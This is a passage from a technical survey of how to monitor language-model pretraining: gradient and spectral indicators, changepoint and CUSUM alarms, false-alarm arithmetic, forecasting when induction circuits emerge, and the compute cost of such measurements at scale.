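The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights. In OLMo 2 7B, it fell almost steadily while effective rank went through its phases, so it would not have revealed those phases. It is more useful for detecting an unstable optimizer. A spike in the gradient norm and the training loss, followed by a return to earlier levels, suggests a bad batch or a learning rate that is too high. A new circuit should instead leave a lasting change in the model's predictions on fixed text.

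Instability and a change in the model's predictions can occur together, since a model that is changing quickly may also have large gradients. To separate them, a team can restart from a checkpoint saved before the spike, using different batches or a lower learning rate. If the spike disappears but the predictions still change, the change didn't depend on the instability.

### The spectrum of recent updates

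An update has a direction as well as a size. If recent updates mostly point the same way, training is moving the weights along few directions. To measure this, a team collects the last W weight changes δ₁, …, δ_W and computes a W × W table of their dot products:

Gᵢⱼ = δᵢ · δⱼ

The square roots of the table's eigenvalues are the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which show how much of the movement lies along each direction. For two updates of length 1 at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1, so s₁/s₂ = 1. If their cosine similarity is 0.8 instead, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and the ratio is 3.

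Spectral-edge methods find the largest ratio between neighboring singular values, which separates a few dominant directions from the rest. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) applied this approach to a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, with four random seeds and a checkpoint every 200 steps. In every run, the ratio of the second to the third singular value (s₂/s₃) rose, leveled off and then collapsed at about step 7,500. But in two of the four runs, the loss was more closely correlated with the size of the average update than with this ratio.

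In a second experiment, Xu trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on one set of web text and then switched to another at step 17,800. The spectrum changed noticeably within 200 to 400 steps of the switch. But the learning-rate schedule changed at the same point, so the new data may not have been the cause. Validation loss also fell from 3.291 to 3.162 at the first checkpoint after the switch, so it showed a change at least as early as the spectrum did.

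Whether the ratio or the loss changed first depended on the window size, W. For GPT-2, the loss changed one checkpoint before the ratio with W = 10, but two checkpoints after it with W = 30, where Xu describes the ratio as a leading indicator. However, Xu defines a window by its first update. If the comparison dates windows the same way, the ratio for step 14,000 with W = 30 uses updates up to step 20,000, so a lead of 400 steps would give no warning. The best ratio to watch also changed with the window size, and Xu identified it by its correlation with the loss, which a team couldn't do in advance.

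The companion paper *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) tested the idea on grokking in small models. All 24 runs with weight decay eventually generalized, and the gap between the second and third eigenvalues had shrunk by then, typically by a large factor. Only one of the 24 runs without weight decay generalized. Weight decay may have caused both the shrinking gap and the generalization, so these results don't establish a low false-alarm rate. The gap also shrank in the Dyck and SCAN controls, though more gradually. A stronger test would include runs with weight decay that never generalize.

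The spectrum also depends on the optimizer. On the same 51-million-parameter model, AdamW produced two dominant directions and Muon produced one. A team that changes optimizers therefore needs a new baseline.

These measurements can cover the whole model or one part. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) uses only the 131,072 attention weights of a two-layer model. For large models, a team can project each update onto 100 random directions and store only the results. In Xu's tests with W = 10, the projection changed s₂/s₃ by 7.4% on average and 20% at worst.

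### Why agreement early in training is weak evidence

Most of the dated changes above fall within the first 1% or so of training. The table adds a result computed from weights alone.

| Measurement | Model | When it changed | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition Index (Rahbar) | Pythia-410M | Step 256 | 0.2% |
| Paths through the layers (Song and colleagues) | Pythia-1.4B | Steps 256–512 | 0.2–0.4% |
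| Output weights (He and colleagues) | Pythia, three sizes | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% |
| Activation similarity (Bayazit and colleagues) | Pythia-1B | 128 million to 4 billion tokens | 0.04–1.3% |
| Activation similarity (Bayazit and colleagues) | OLMo-1B | 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens | 0.1–1.1% |

The five results in the table do not necessarily confirm one event, because almost everything changes at this stage. The learning rate is rising, the loss is falling fastest, and the model is learning which tokens are common. Indicators that respond to any of these changes will agree even if none of them responds to a new circuit.

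*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the unembedding matrix, which converts the final hidden state into a score for each token. It combines six measures of change in the matrix's weights and looks for a period when all six are high. To rule out coincidence, it shifts each series in time by a random amount, which preserves the series' shape but breaks its alignment with the others. The six measures aligned better in the real data than in the shifted data.

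This test rules out accidental alignment, but not a shared cause. If the rising learning rate during warmup makes every measure move early, shifting the series will spread those movements across the run, and the real data will still look unusually well aligned. A team could test for this by training small models with different warmup lengths and checking whether the indicator changes at a different time.

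A related problem with early behavioral tests is that an early jump in accuracy may reflect better use of information that the hidden state already contained. After the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gave a higher probability to "is" than to "are". When He and colleagues combined the same hidden state with the final model's unembedding matrix, "are" became more probable. In small training runs, raising only the unembedding matrix's learning rate closed this kind of gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

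Changes later in training would provide a harder test. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes one such change in OLMo 2 1B, using prompts in which some labels occur twice and others only once. At the first three checkpoints, the model gave a label on 60% to 73% of the prompts whose labels occurred once, but at the last three it did so on only 3% to 17%. It therefore learned to withhold a label on these prompts between 315 and 839 billion tokens, or 8% to 21% of the way through training.

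The evidence comes from six checkpoints with 30 prompts each, so a team would first need to find out more precisely when the change happened and what caused it inside the model. Reblitz-Richardson's early series of labeled probes on the same model ends at 76 billion tokens, too early to help. But Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through the full OLMo 2 1B run, so checking whether effective rank changed at the same time would require no new training.

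## Turning a logged signal into an alarm or a forecast

A logged curve helps during a run only if the team has decided beforehand what kind of change should prompt action. An alarm is a rule for when to alert the team, based on the readings so far. A forecast also predicts when an event will happen. Researchers found most published dates for structural changes by looking back over a finished curve, without using an alarm or a forecast.

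### Finding a change in a finished curve

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed a complete LLC curve and looked for plateaus. Changepoint algorithms offer a more general method. They divide a series of readings into segments and choose the breaks that minimize

(sum of squared distances between each reading and its segment's average) + (penalty × number of breaks)

Without the penalty, the best solution would put every reading in its own segment. PELT, the algorithm Rahbar used on the Ignition Index, finds the best set of breaks without trying every combination.

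For the readings 1, 1, 2, 1, 5, 6, 5, the squared distances from the mean add up to 30 if all seven form one segment. A break before the first 5 reduces that sum to 1.4, or 13.4 with the penalty of 12 for adding a break. This total is lower, so the algorithm places the change at the fifth reading. After only five readings, though, the total is 12 with one segment and 12.75 with two, so the algorithm finds no change. A team running it live would not detect the change until the sixth reading. The wait is longer when the change is gradual or the readings are noisy.

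In a live run, the newest readings matter most, but they are also the hardest to judge because they fall at the edge of the series. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applied this kind of segmentation to grammar scores from saved checkpoints and trimmed both ends of each series to avoid edge effects.

### Rules that use only past readings

The simplest online rule is a fixed threshold, which raises an alarm at the first reading outside a set limit. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces this rule to factory quality control in the 1920s. Because the rule ignores earlier readings, it can be very slow to detect a small change.

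A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence over time. Suppose a team has scaled an indicator so that its normal readings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and wants to detect a lasting rise of 1. After each reading xₙ, it updates a running total:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + xₙ − 0.5)

The alarm fires when W exceeds a limit b. The 0.5 is halfway between the old average and the new one, so W tends to stay near zero before the change and grow by about 0.5 per reading afterwards. Readings of 1.2, 0.4 and 1.9 would raise W from 0 to 0.7, 0.6 and 2.0, though none of them would exceed a fixed threshold of 3.

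Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. The table gives the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation, assuming the noise is normally distributed and independent between readings.

| Average readings between false alarms | Delay with a fixed threshold | Delay with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 readings | 6 readings |
| 1,000 | 55 readings | 10 readings |
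| 10,000 | 305 readings | 15 readings |

The CUSUM delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, and Halme and Koivunen explain that no rule can do better in the long run. CUSUM's advantage over a fixed threshold disappears for large changes, since the threshold usually catches a jump of four standard deviations at the first or second reading.

With one reading every 1,000 steps, as in most of Pythia's public checkpoints, even ten readings cover 21 billion tokens, far more training than an induction circuit needs to form. Training curves also violate the assumptions behind the table. The loss drifts downward even when nothing unusual happens, and neighboring readings are similar, so a team has to estimate the normal trend first and should expect more false alarms than the formula predicts.

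### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a team watches 50 independent indicators, and each exceeds its fixed threshold by chance once in 1,000 readings. The chance that at least one alarm fires at any given reading is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, so the team would get a false alarm about every 20 readings. Over 154 readings, the number of checkpoints in a Pythia run, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% for a single indicator and above 99.9% for all 50 together.

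For a set of 50 indicators to get back to one false alarm per 1,000 readings, each indicator could have only one per 50,000. That would raise the CUSUM delay from about 10 readings to 18, and the fixed-threshold delay from 55 to more than 1,000. Real indicators overlap, so 50 of them would produce fewer separate false alarms than 50 unrelated ones, but they would also provide less independent evidence.

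A team also has to decide which error to limit. Halme and Koivunen point out that limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm leads to long detection delays, especially for changes that come late. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes dividing the error by the expected monitoring time, so that a longer run may have more false alarms. In practice, a training team could allow a fixed rate of false alarms, such as one a week across everything it logs.

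Another option is to add the CUSUM totals of all the indicators and set one limit for the sum. This suits detecting a change that moves many indicators slightly, but it would work badly early in training, when almost every indicator moves anyway.

### Alarms on the training loss

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an alarm used during the pretraining of a 375-billion-parameter model. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the last 35 minutes of training loss. If ten consecutive steps had a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2, it restarted the run from a checkpoint saved at or before the first of those steps. A looser test, with five steps and limits of 0.95 and 0.99, only notified the engineers. Requiring several high steps in a row filters out brief spikes, and half of the spikes in the first phase of the run's final history lasted four steps or fewer.

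These limits work only while the normal loss stays in the same range. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase, 1.10 just after the team switched to a new data mixture, and 0.98 at the end of the second phase. That last average is already above the lower limit in both tests, so the same limits could not have suited both phases.

The monitor detects a spike only after it has begun. The team later checked whether the gradient norm could have been used to predict spikes, and found that it was informative only in the last ten steps before one. Even then, the rise in the gradient norm may have been part of the spike itself.

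In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well such monitors predict failure. They replayed the logs of 100 failed runs and 200 similar healthy ones, showing each monitor only the data up to each checkpoint. When they allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs, the best monitor, which used decision trees on statistics of the curves, caught 41% of the failures. Large language models that also read each run's settings, description and code caught 36%. This ranking excludes a monitor that applied a threshold to the same quantity used to define 38 of the failures.

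At those rates, a monitor's usefulness to a team would depend on how often runs fail. If 5 runs in 100 fail, it would catch about 2 of them and raise 19 false alarms among the 95 healthy ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be real.

Other signals may give earlier warning than the loss does. In a run with an injected fault, *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the spectrum of weight updates departed from its baseline about 4,000 steps before the loss turned upward. The loss and gradient norm were still falling then. That much warning is useful, but one faulty run can't show how often the spectrum departs from its baseline when nothing is wrong.

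### Forecasting induction before training starts

These alarms all concern instability, but a developmental indicator should signal a new structure or ability. The induction circuit is the best test case because researchers know which of its components forms first.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, forecast its formation from the training settings alone. They trained models with different batch and context sizes, fitted connected straight lines to each finished curve of induction scores, and took the first bend as the onset. The number of training tokens at onset was close to

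N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C the number of tokens in each. Predicted and observed onsets had a correlation of 0.986 over models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

For Pythia, which trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. That is somewhat early, since Pythia's induction heads had not formed by 1.07 billion. A formula fitted over several orders of magnitude can be off by that much and still correlate very well with the data. It also gives the same estimate for every run with the same settings, so a team can't use it to tell whether its own run is early or late.

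### What public checkpoints can show

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Gunner Howe, tries to forecast induction in individual runs, using the previous-token head as a precursor. The indicator is the largest share of attention that any early-layer head gives to the preceding token, and the alarm fires when it reaches 0.10. Induction counts as present when the copy advantage (the drop in loss on the second copy of a repeated random sequence) reaches 2 nats.

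Howe first tested the idea retrospectively on public checkpoints. In Pythia, the previous-token score was already 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, while the copy advantage was only 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, near 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage had risen to 9.7 nats. A first-generation OLMo model had a previous-token score of 0.43 at 8 billion tokens and passed the copying threshold by 12 billion. In OLMo 2, the previous-token head was present at 1 billion tokens, but the model could not copy until some point between then and the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion.

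The order was therefore the same in all three model families, as expected, since the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. But we can't tell from these suites whether the precursor's timing predicts when induction appears in a particular run. All five Pythia series that Howe examined changed at the same checkpoint, so there was no difference in timing to predict.

Howe attributes this to public suites having only one run per configuration. *PolyPythias* has more seeds, but its checkpoints are up to 1,000 steps apart around the time induction appears. If the onset varied by a few hundred steps between seeds, most of that variation would fall between two checkpoints.

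### Thirty runs with different seeds

To get runs with finer measurements, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using identical settings but different random seeds. Each token depended on the one before it, and some sequences repeated within the context at varying distances, so learning induction would help the models predict the next token.

Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Runs in which the previous-token head formed earlier also developed induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time until induction appeared.

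A threshold on the training loss also ranked the runs with a correlation of 0.977, though Howe chose the best threshold with hindsight. Its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it fired 25 steps after the event. The loss was falling because induction was already forming. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a signal gives useful warning.

Howe then used 15 of the runs to turn the alarm into a forecast that induction would occur 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. If the alarm fired at step 5,500, the forecast would be steps 6,325 to 6,625. Induction occurred within the forecast range in all of the other 15 runs. This 300-step range improves on a constant guess, which would have needed a range of 1,750 steps to cover all 30 runs.

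Howe preregistered the next tests, fixing the rule and the passing mark before training the models. The forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and fewer repetitions, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. It would have failed after larger changes to the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and event.

A proportional rule predicted the event more reliably. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event. Howe therefore set a new interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and it contained the event in all five runs at a learning rate not used before. But for an alarm at step 5,500, the new interval runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is more than four times as wide as the original. A team whose training settings differ from those of its calibration runs would get a much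 less precise forecast.

### Runs built so that induction can't form

Nearly every ordinary transformer learns induction, so Howe had to create runs that would not learn it to measure false alarms. Howe trained ten models on the same artificial language without the repeated sequences, so learning induction would not have helped them predict the text. Another five models had only one layer, so they could not form the induction circuit.

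The alarm never fired in these runs, but they were an easy test because the precursor and the event were absent for the same reason. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the ten models without repetition, but it didn't. In that language, the odds for the next token depend only on the current one, so attending to the preceding token brings no benefit.

Howe then designed a language in which the next token also depends on the previous one, so a previous-token head helps prediction whether or not the model can learn induction. The alarm fired in all ten runs where induction was blocked, between steps 650 and 4,400.

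This failure matters for real models because natural text is more like the second language. A word often depends on the two words before it, so a previous-token head is useful even without induction. In ordinary pretraining, the simple rule may look reliable mainly because induction almost always follows.

To fix this, Howe also required an early, partial rise in copying at the same evaluation. Copying alone was unreliable too, because it briefly triggered false alarms in 2 of the 10 runs where induction formed. The combined rule raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs in either language. In the second language, it also ranked the ten successful runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified the combination before collecting these results.

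Howe counts 33 blocked runs in total, with no false alarms from the appropriate version of the rule. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 9% at the 95% confidence level. The runs also share a few simple designs, and a new kind of language could expose a new failure, as the second kind did.

Howe is the study's only author, and the only record of the preregistration is the history of Howe's own public code repository. The controlled runs used tiny models and artificial languages and tested only one ability, whose circuit was already well understood. But Howe ran everything on a single consumer graphics card, so others could repeat the experiments cheaply.

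### Signals that don't depend on a known circuit

If a team doesn't know the precursor of an important change, a general statistic of weights or activations may not reliably warn of it. Howe tested one such statistic, a label-free spectral measure, on grokking (delayed generalization). It initially gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a preregistered confirmation test because it fired on new runs that never generalized. Within individual runs, it had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to the training procedure to speed up or delay grokking.

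The same doubt applies to other results on grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracked a measure of how much the result of two gradient updates depends on their order. The measure rose before generalization in 11 of 13 small runs, sometimes when less than 3% of the time to generalization had passed. But 12 of the 13 runs generalized, which leaves only one run for measuring false alarms.

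The same study reports a close fit between the lead time and the time of generalization. Much of that fit is automatic, because if the signal always comes very early, the lead time nearly equals the time of generalization. The formula also needs the time of generalization as an input, which is what a team would want to predict. In related experiments, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that the size of this signal separated tasks that grokked from those that didn't, but only in retrospect.

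*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tested label-free alarms for loss of ability in small image encoders. The encoders learned to represent three known properties of artificial images, and many later lost part of that information abruptly. Kakati applied CUSUM and two similar rules to saved training records of the loss and of label-free statistics such as effective rank. The best combinations of rule and signal fired within ten epochs before or after the start of the decline in 9 of 26 cases, so some of these alarms gave no advance warning. One of the best combinations also fired in 2 of 13 runs without a decline, and others fired in 5 or more.

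In most cases the statistics moved in the direction researchers usually consider good. Effective rank rose while the encoder was losing information, because effective rank doesn't measure what the activations represent.

One statistic did detect 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm, but Kakati had mistakenly computed it on groups of images that shared one property and differed in the others. Forming these groups requires knowing the properties in advance, which is the kind of knowledge label-free monitoring is supposed to avoid.

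### An unknown precursor and a single large run

A team can still aim to detect an ability with no known precursor soon after it appears. The most direct way is to measure the ability itself with a graded score, such as the probability of the right answer. An alarm set on a partial rise in that score will sometimes go off before the model performs reliably, but the team shouldn't count on this. In Howe's 30 runs, the early rise in copying gave no information about when induction would appear.

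To find a precursor, the team could train smaller pilot models with several seeds on the planned data mixture, note when the ability appears, and look for signals that consistently appear before it. It could then repeat the runs without the data that teaches the ability and check whether the same signals still appear. Howe thinks these blocked runs would be the most useful part of the method for large developers.

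The approach has two weaknesses. A model could learn an ability such as finding software vulnerabilities from many kinds of code and text, so nobody may know which documents to remove. And if the ability appears only at the scale of the final run, the pilots will contain no successes to learn a precursor from.

Researchers could practice building alarms on existing public checkpoints. Some of the small Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues tested never learned to repeat a string of numbers. Researchers could choose an alarm using some seeds and test it on the rest, using the failed runs to measure false alarms. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps may be frequent enough, because the successful runs learned the task at very different times.

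Past runs can also show what normal training looks like. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the complete curves of three related runs, and its error in forecasting new loss curves fell by 39%. They were predicting loss, so the result doesn't show that past runs would help predict abilities. It does suggest that developers should keep their old logs with the settings and code that produced them.

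The team can't measure a false-alarm rate on the large run, because there is only one outcome. It can limit the harm from a wrong call by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. A sensitive alarm might trigger a larger set of behavioral tests, and the team would pause the run only if those tests confirmed a problem. The tests should start at the first suspicious reading, because requiring two in a row would miss a reversal like the one in Olmo 3 that appeared at only one checkpoint.

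An alarm can also help a team preserve evidence. *K2-Horizon* reports saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps but later deleting most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. Even if an alarm fires after the change it detects, a team alerted before the deletion could keep the checkpoints on either side of the change and find out what happened.

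## What the measurements cost at scale

An alarm can go off only when a new reading arrives, so a team needs to know how many readings its compute budget allows. For most indicators, that depends on the number of tokens processed per reading relative to the number in the training run.

### The basic ratio

In a forward pass, which turns text into predictions, each of a model's N parameters takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The pass therefore costs about 2N operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass to compute gradients, and this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training on D tokens thus costs about 6ND operations. If a team evaluates the model K times on T tokens each, the evaluations cost this share of the run:

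2NKT / 6ND = KT / (3D)

The model's size cancels because the compute for evaluation and training grows with it by the same factor. In a run of 6 trillion tokens, 1,000 evaluations of 1 million tokens each take 10⁹ / (1.8 × 10¹³), or about 0.006%, of the run's compute. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number in use, and it still cancels. The formula leaves out the compute for comparing positions in attention, which grows with the length of the text but roughly cancels if the evaluation texts are about as long as the training sequences.

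This arithmetic covers slice losses and behavioral tests that score fixed answers. Linear probes and activation statistics need the same kind of forward pass and little additional computation. For a 7-billion-parameter model whose activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, computing the covariance of 15,000 vectors takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations, while a forward pass over a million tokens takes nearly 30,000 times as many. A team can therefore calculate effective rank from the same pass that gives the slice losses. Statistics of weight updates need much less computation than that pass, since projecting an update onto 100 random directions takes about as many operations as scoring 100 tokens.

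A very large probe dataset of a million labeled texts produces about 8 gigabytes of saved activations per layer, or 260 gigabytes for 32 layers. The team can delete the activations after fitting the probes.

### Why generated answers cost more

Generating a token takes about the same 2N operations as scoring one, but it usually takes much longer. When a model scores a text, the GPU reads each weight from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens. When the model generates an answer, each token depends on the ones before, so the GPU has to read all the weights again for every token.

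Liu and colleagues, who trained probes to predict benchmark results from activations, used GPUs that can read 960 gigabytes per second and perform at most about 1,100 trillion operations per second. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Reading them takes about 15 milliseconds, while the calculations for one token take about 0.013 milliseconds. Answers generated at the same time can share each read of the weights, but it would take more than 1,000 of them to use the GPU's full computing speed, and each answer needs memory for its own context.

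Generated answers also tend to be long, especially when the model reasons in writing. Liu and colleagues took 0.78 hours to run one full evaluation of the Olmo 3 7B base model on six benchmarks with generated answers, and 0.05 hours with their small-transformer probe. The probe first needs training labels, which come from generated answers to a separate set of questions.

| Olmo 3 7B version | Collecting labels | Training the probe | Speedup per evaluation | Evaluations needed to save time |
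|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.9 hours | 2.5 hours | 15.6 times | 12 |
| Instruct | 35.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 61.4 times | 11 |
| Think (writes long reasoning) | 112 hours | 2.6 hours | 231.8 times | 9 |

The base model's break-even point follows from the measured times, since each evaluation saves 0.73 hours and the preparation takes 8.4.

The saving looks smaller when the probe is compared with generating answers to fewer questions. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for 50 evaluations, using 2% of the questions for the smaller sample. On MMLU, the sample's error was 3.2 percentage points, against 1.6 for the probe. But their measured times would allow a much larger sample. Fifty probe evaluations of the base model take 10.9 hours including preparation, and 50 full evaluations take 39 hours, so the model could answer about 28% of the questions in the time the probe takes. That is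 about 3,900 of MMLU's 14,000 test questions, enough for a standard error of at most 0.8 points. For a base model and a few dozen checkpoints, a random sample of questions would probably be more accurate than the probe on a benchmark of this size, and simpler to run. The probe's advantage grows with the number of evaluations, because the preparation happens only once.

A team that uses the probe may be able to reduce its compute. When the probe used only the first 16 of the model's 32 layers, its average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.77. With eight layers, it fell to 0.70. Stopping the forward pass after layer 16 would halve it.

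### Indicators that need gradients

Each step of an LLC estimate needs a gradient, so it takes about 6N operations per token, the same as training. Each estimate processes T tokens, where T is the product of the number of chains, the steps per chain, the sequences per batch and the tokens per sequence. K estimates therefore use KT/D of the run's compute, three times as much as forward passes over the same text.

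Ji and colleagues used little compute for their full-model estimates on Pythia-1B. Each estimate ran two chains of 210 steps on batches of eight 128-token sequences, for a total of 430,080 tokens. Repeating this at all 154 checkpoints takes about 0.02% of the compute used for the training run.

Estimating each component separately takes far more compute. The same sweep also covered each of the 144 attention heads and MLPs and each of the 16 layers, on two versions of the bracket task. In total it processed about 16.5 billion tokens, or at most 5.5% of the compute used to train Pythia-1B. The true figure is lower because the backward pass can stop at the layer containing the component.

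Susceptibilities come from the same kind of sampling, but Gordon and colleagues used much longer chains to calculate them. For Pythia-14M, they ran four chains of 100 draws each, with 55 steps between draws and 16 sequences per batch, or 4 × 100 × 55 × 16 = 352,000 sequences for one checkpoint. The number of tokens depends on the sequence length, so the table covers both the short sequences that Ji and colleagues used and Pythia's full context of 2,048 tokens. It gives the tokens for one set of chains at one checkpoint as a share of the 300 billion in Pythia's training run.

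| Settings | Sequences | Cost at 128 tokens each | Cost at 2,048 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, full Pythia-1B | 3,360 | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| Gordon and colleagues, Pythia-14M | 352,000 | 0.015% | 0.24% |
| Gordon and colleagues, Pythia-70M | 1,280,000 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Gordon and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B | 1,024,000 | 0.04% | 0.7% |

Using the Pythia-14M settings at all 154 checkpoints would take between 2% and 37% as much compute as the training run. That estimate excludes the forward passes that measure the chosen tokens after each draw.

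The hardware that Gordon and colleagues used also suggests that the measurements need a lot of compute. They ran the three smaller models they list (14, 70 and 160 million parameters) on 16 H200 GPUs each, and the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models on 40. No run took longer than five days, so the largest used at most 4,800 GPU-hours, though they did not log the exact figure. Training Pythia-1.4B from scratch would take about 1,750 GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of an H200's peak speed. Measuring one finished checkpoint may therefore have taken more GPU time than training the model would.

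A small sampling budget can produce a poor estimate. In the sweep by Ji and colleagues, the chains drifted so far that the sampled models no longer made similar predictions. For the final checkpoint, they also ran a slower sampler that checks every proposed step, and these chains passed their convergence tests. For each component, this sampler used four chains of 768 steps on a fixed set of 128 sequences, or about 50 million tokens of forward passes without caching. That is about 50 times the compute used per component in the sweep. Sampling all 144 components at one checkpoint this way takes about 0.8% of the training run's compute.

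At the temperature Ji and colleagues chose, the slower sampler ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace does. Their estimate of the trace used 32 random directions, which took roughly a sixteenth as much compute as the sampler if the calculation for each direction takes about as long as two gradients. The full Fisher spectrum took 128 such calculations for each component and checkpoint, which they did in slow 64-bit arithmetic. For the whole series, that is up to about 30% of the compute used to train Pythia-1B.

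A team that logs only the trace, tr F, can estimate it from ordinary gradients, using tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. One gradient of the summed log probabilities covers a whole batch, so the team doesn't need a separate gradient for each token. The squared length of that gradient, divided by the number of tokens, is an unbiased estimate of tr F, because the contributions from different positions are independent with mean zero and their cross terms cancel on average. Each batch gives one noisy value, so the team averages over many batches.

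### Does the relative cost fall with scale?

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities to decide how to reweight training data. They measure compute in forward passes over a sequence and count a backward pass as three. Training their 3-million-parameter language model took about 15 million forward passes, while measuring one checkpoint took about 40 million. Measuring enough tokens to speed up or delay the induction circuit took 7.7 billion, about 500 times as many as training.

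*Cheap Developmental Indicators for Large Training Runs* argues that measuring a checkpoint takes less compute relative to training as models get larger. If developers increase the training data in proportion to model size, training compute grows with the square of the size. The compute needed to measure one checkpoint grows only in proportion to size, as long as the number of components and the amount of text stay fixed. A model 100 times larger would then take 10,000 times as much compute to train but only 100 times as much to measure.

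KT/(3D) is smaller for larger runs only because D is larger, and developers don't always train larger models on more tokens. The Pythia models all trained on 300 billion tokens, so measuring the same amount of text takes the same share of the training compute at 70 million parameters as at 12 billion.

The number of components doesn't stay fixed either. Between those two Pythia models, the number of attention heads rises from 48 to 1,440, so measuring every head would take 30 times as large a share of the run's compute. If the training data had grown in proportion to model size, the share would instead have fallen to about a sixth of the smaller model's. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the number of components grows, but point out that this growth is much slower than the square of the model's size.

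The argument also assumes that larger models don't need much longer chains. The settings Gordon and colleagues chose offer some support, since they only tripled the number of sequences between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters. But their method found 510 clusters of related tokens in the smallest model and only 241 to 358 in the larger ones. They list the difficulty of sampling in more dimensions as one possible reason, so the chains for the larger models may have been too short.

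The compute needed to measure every head grows with the number of heads. Measuring the small model's 16 heads took 40 million forward passes. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, the same number of passes on a modern model would process about 41 billion tokens and use 0.23% of the compute of a 6-trillion-token training run. A 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 64 times as many heads, so measuring them all in the same way would take about 15% of the run's compute for a single checkpoint.

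Wang and Murfet suggest leaving out many of the heads, which gave similar results in their small model, and training a second model to predict susceptibilities. They haven't yet tested the second idea. For now, full susceptibility measurements are practical on a few checkpoints or a few heads of a large run, but not for routine logging.

### What operation counts leave out

The simplest way to run an evaluation is to pause training, but then every GPU in the run has to wait. Pausing for one minute at each of 1,000 readings would have added almost 17 hours to Olmo 3 32B's 47-day run, or 1.5% of its length. That is more than 250 times the 0.006% estimated from the operation count.

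A team can instead send saved copies of the weights to a separate machine. Adding eight GPUs to that run's 1,024 would raise the cost by 0.8%, even if they were sometimes idle. At 400 trillion operations per second each, the eight GPUs could score about 200 million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model in the 68 minutes between readings. That is plenty for forward passes, some generated answers and a modest LLC estimate.

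Evaluating copies also delays the readings. At an average pace of about 5 billion tokens an hour, the run processes about 2.6 billion more tokens during half an hour of copying and testing. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues tracked took about that many tokens to form. A team should subtract this delay from any lead time measured on saved checkpoints.

Computing gradients takes much more memory than scoring. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits in the 141 gigabytes of memory on one H200. An SGLD chain with preconditioning must hold the current weights, their gradients, the original weights and a running average for each weight. At 32-bit precision, which Ji and colleagues used for their chains, these add up to 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 gigabytes. That requires at least four H200s before counting activations. Sampling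 only one attention head takes far less memory because the other weights stay fixed.

The storage needed depends on whether the team wants to restart training from its checkpoints or only test them. A thousand weight-only copies of the same 32-billion-parameter model would fill 64 terabytes. Restarting also requires the optimizer's state, which with AdamW usually brings each checkpoint to about 12 bytes per parameter and the total to 384 terabytes. The losses on 10,000 chosen tokens take only about 40 kilobytes per checkpoint. A team can save space by recording the measurements and then deleting the weights, but it won't be able to calculate an indicator that someone thinks of later.

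Tuning takes staff time, particularly for the LLC. Gordon and colleagues used between 55 and 200 steps per draw, depending on the model, and changed the inverse temperature for the two largest models. Ji and colleagues calibrated their sampler for single heads at one checkpoint, then adjusted the settings by hand for MLPs, layers and the full model. Even a modest search over four step sizes, four localization strengths and three temperatures at three checkpoints takes 144 estimates, and someone has to inspect the chains. Slice losses don't need this search, but someone still has to choose the texts and check them for contamination.

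### A costed panel

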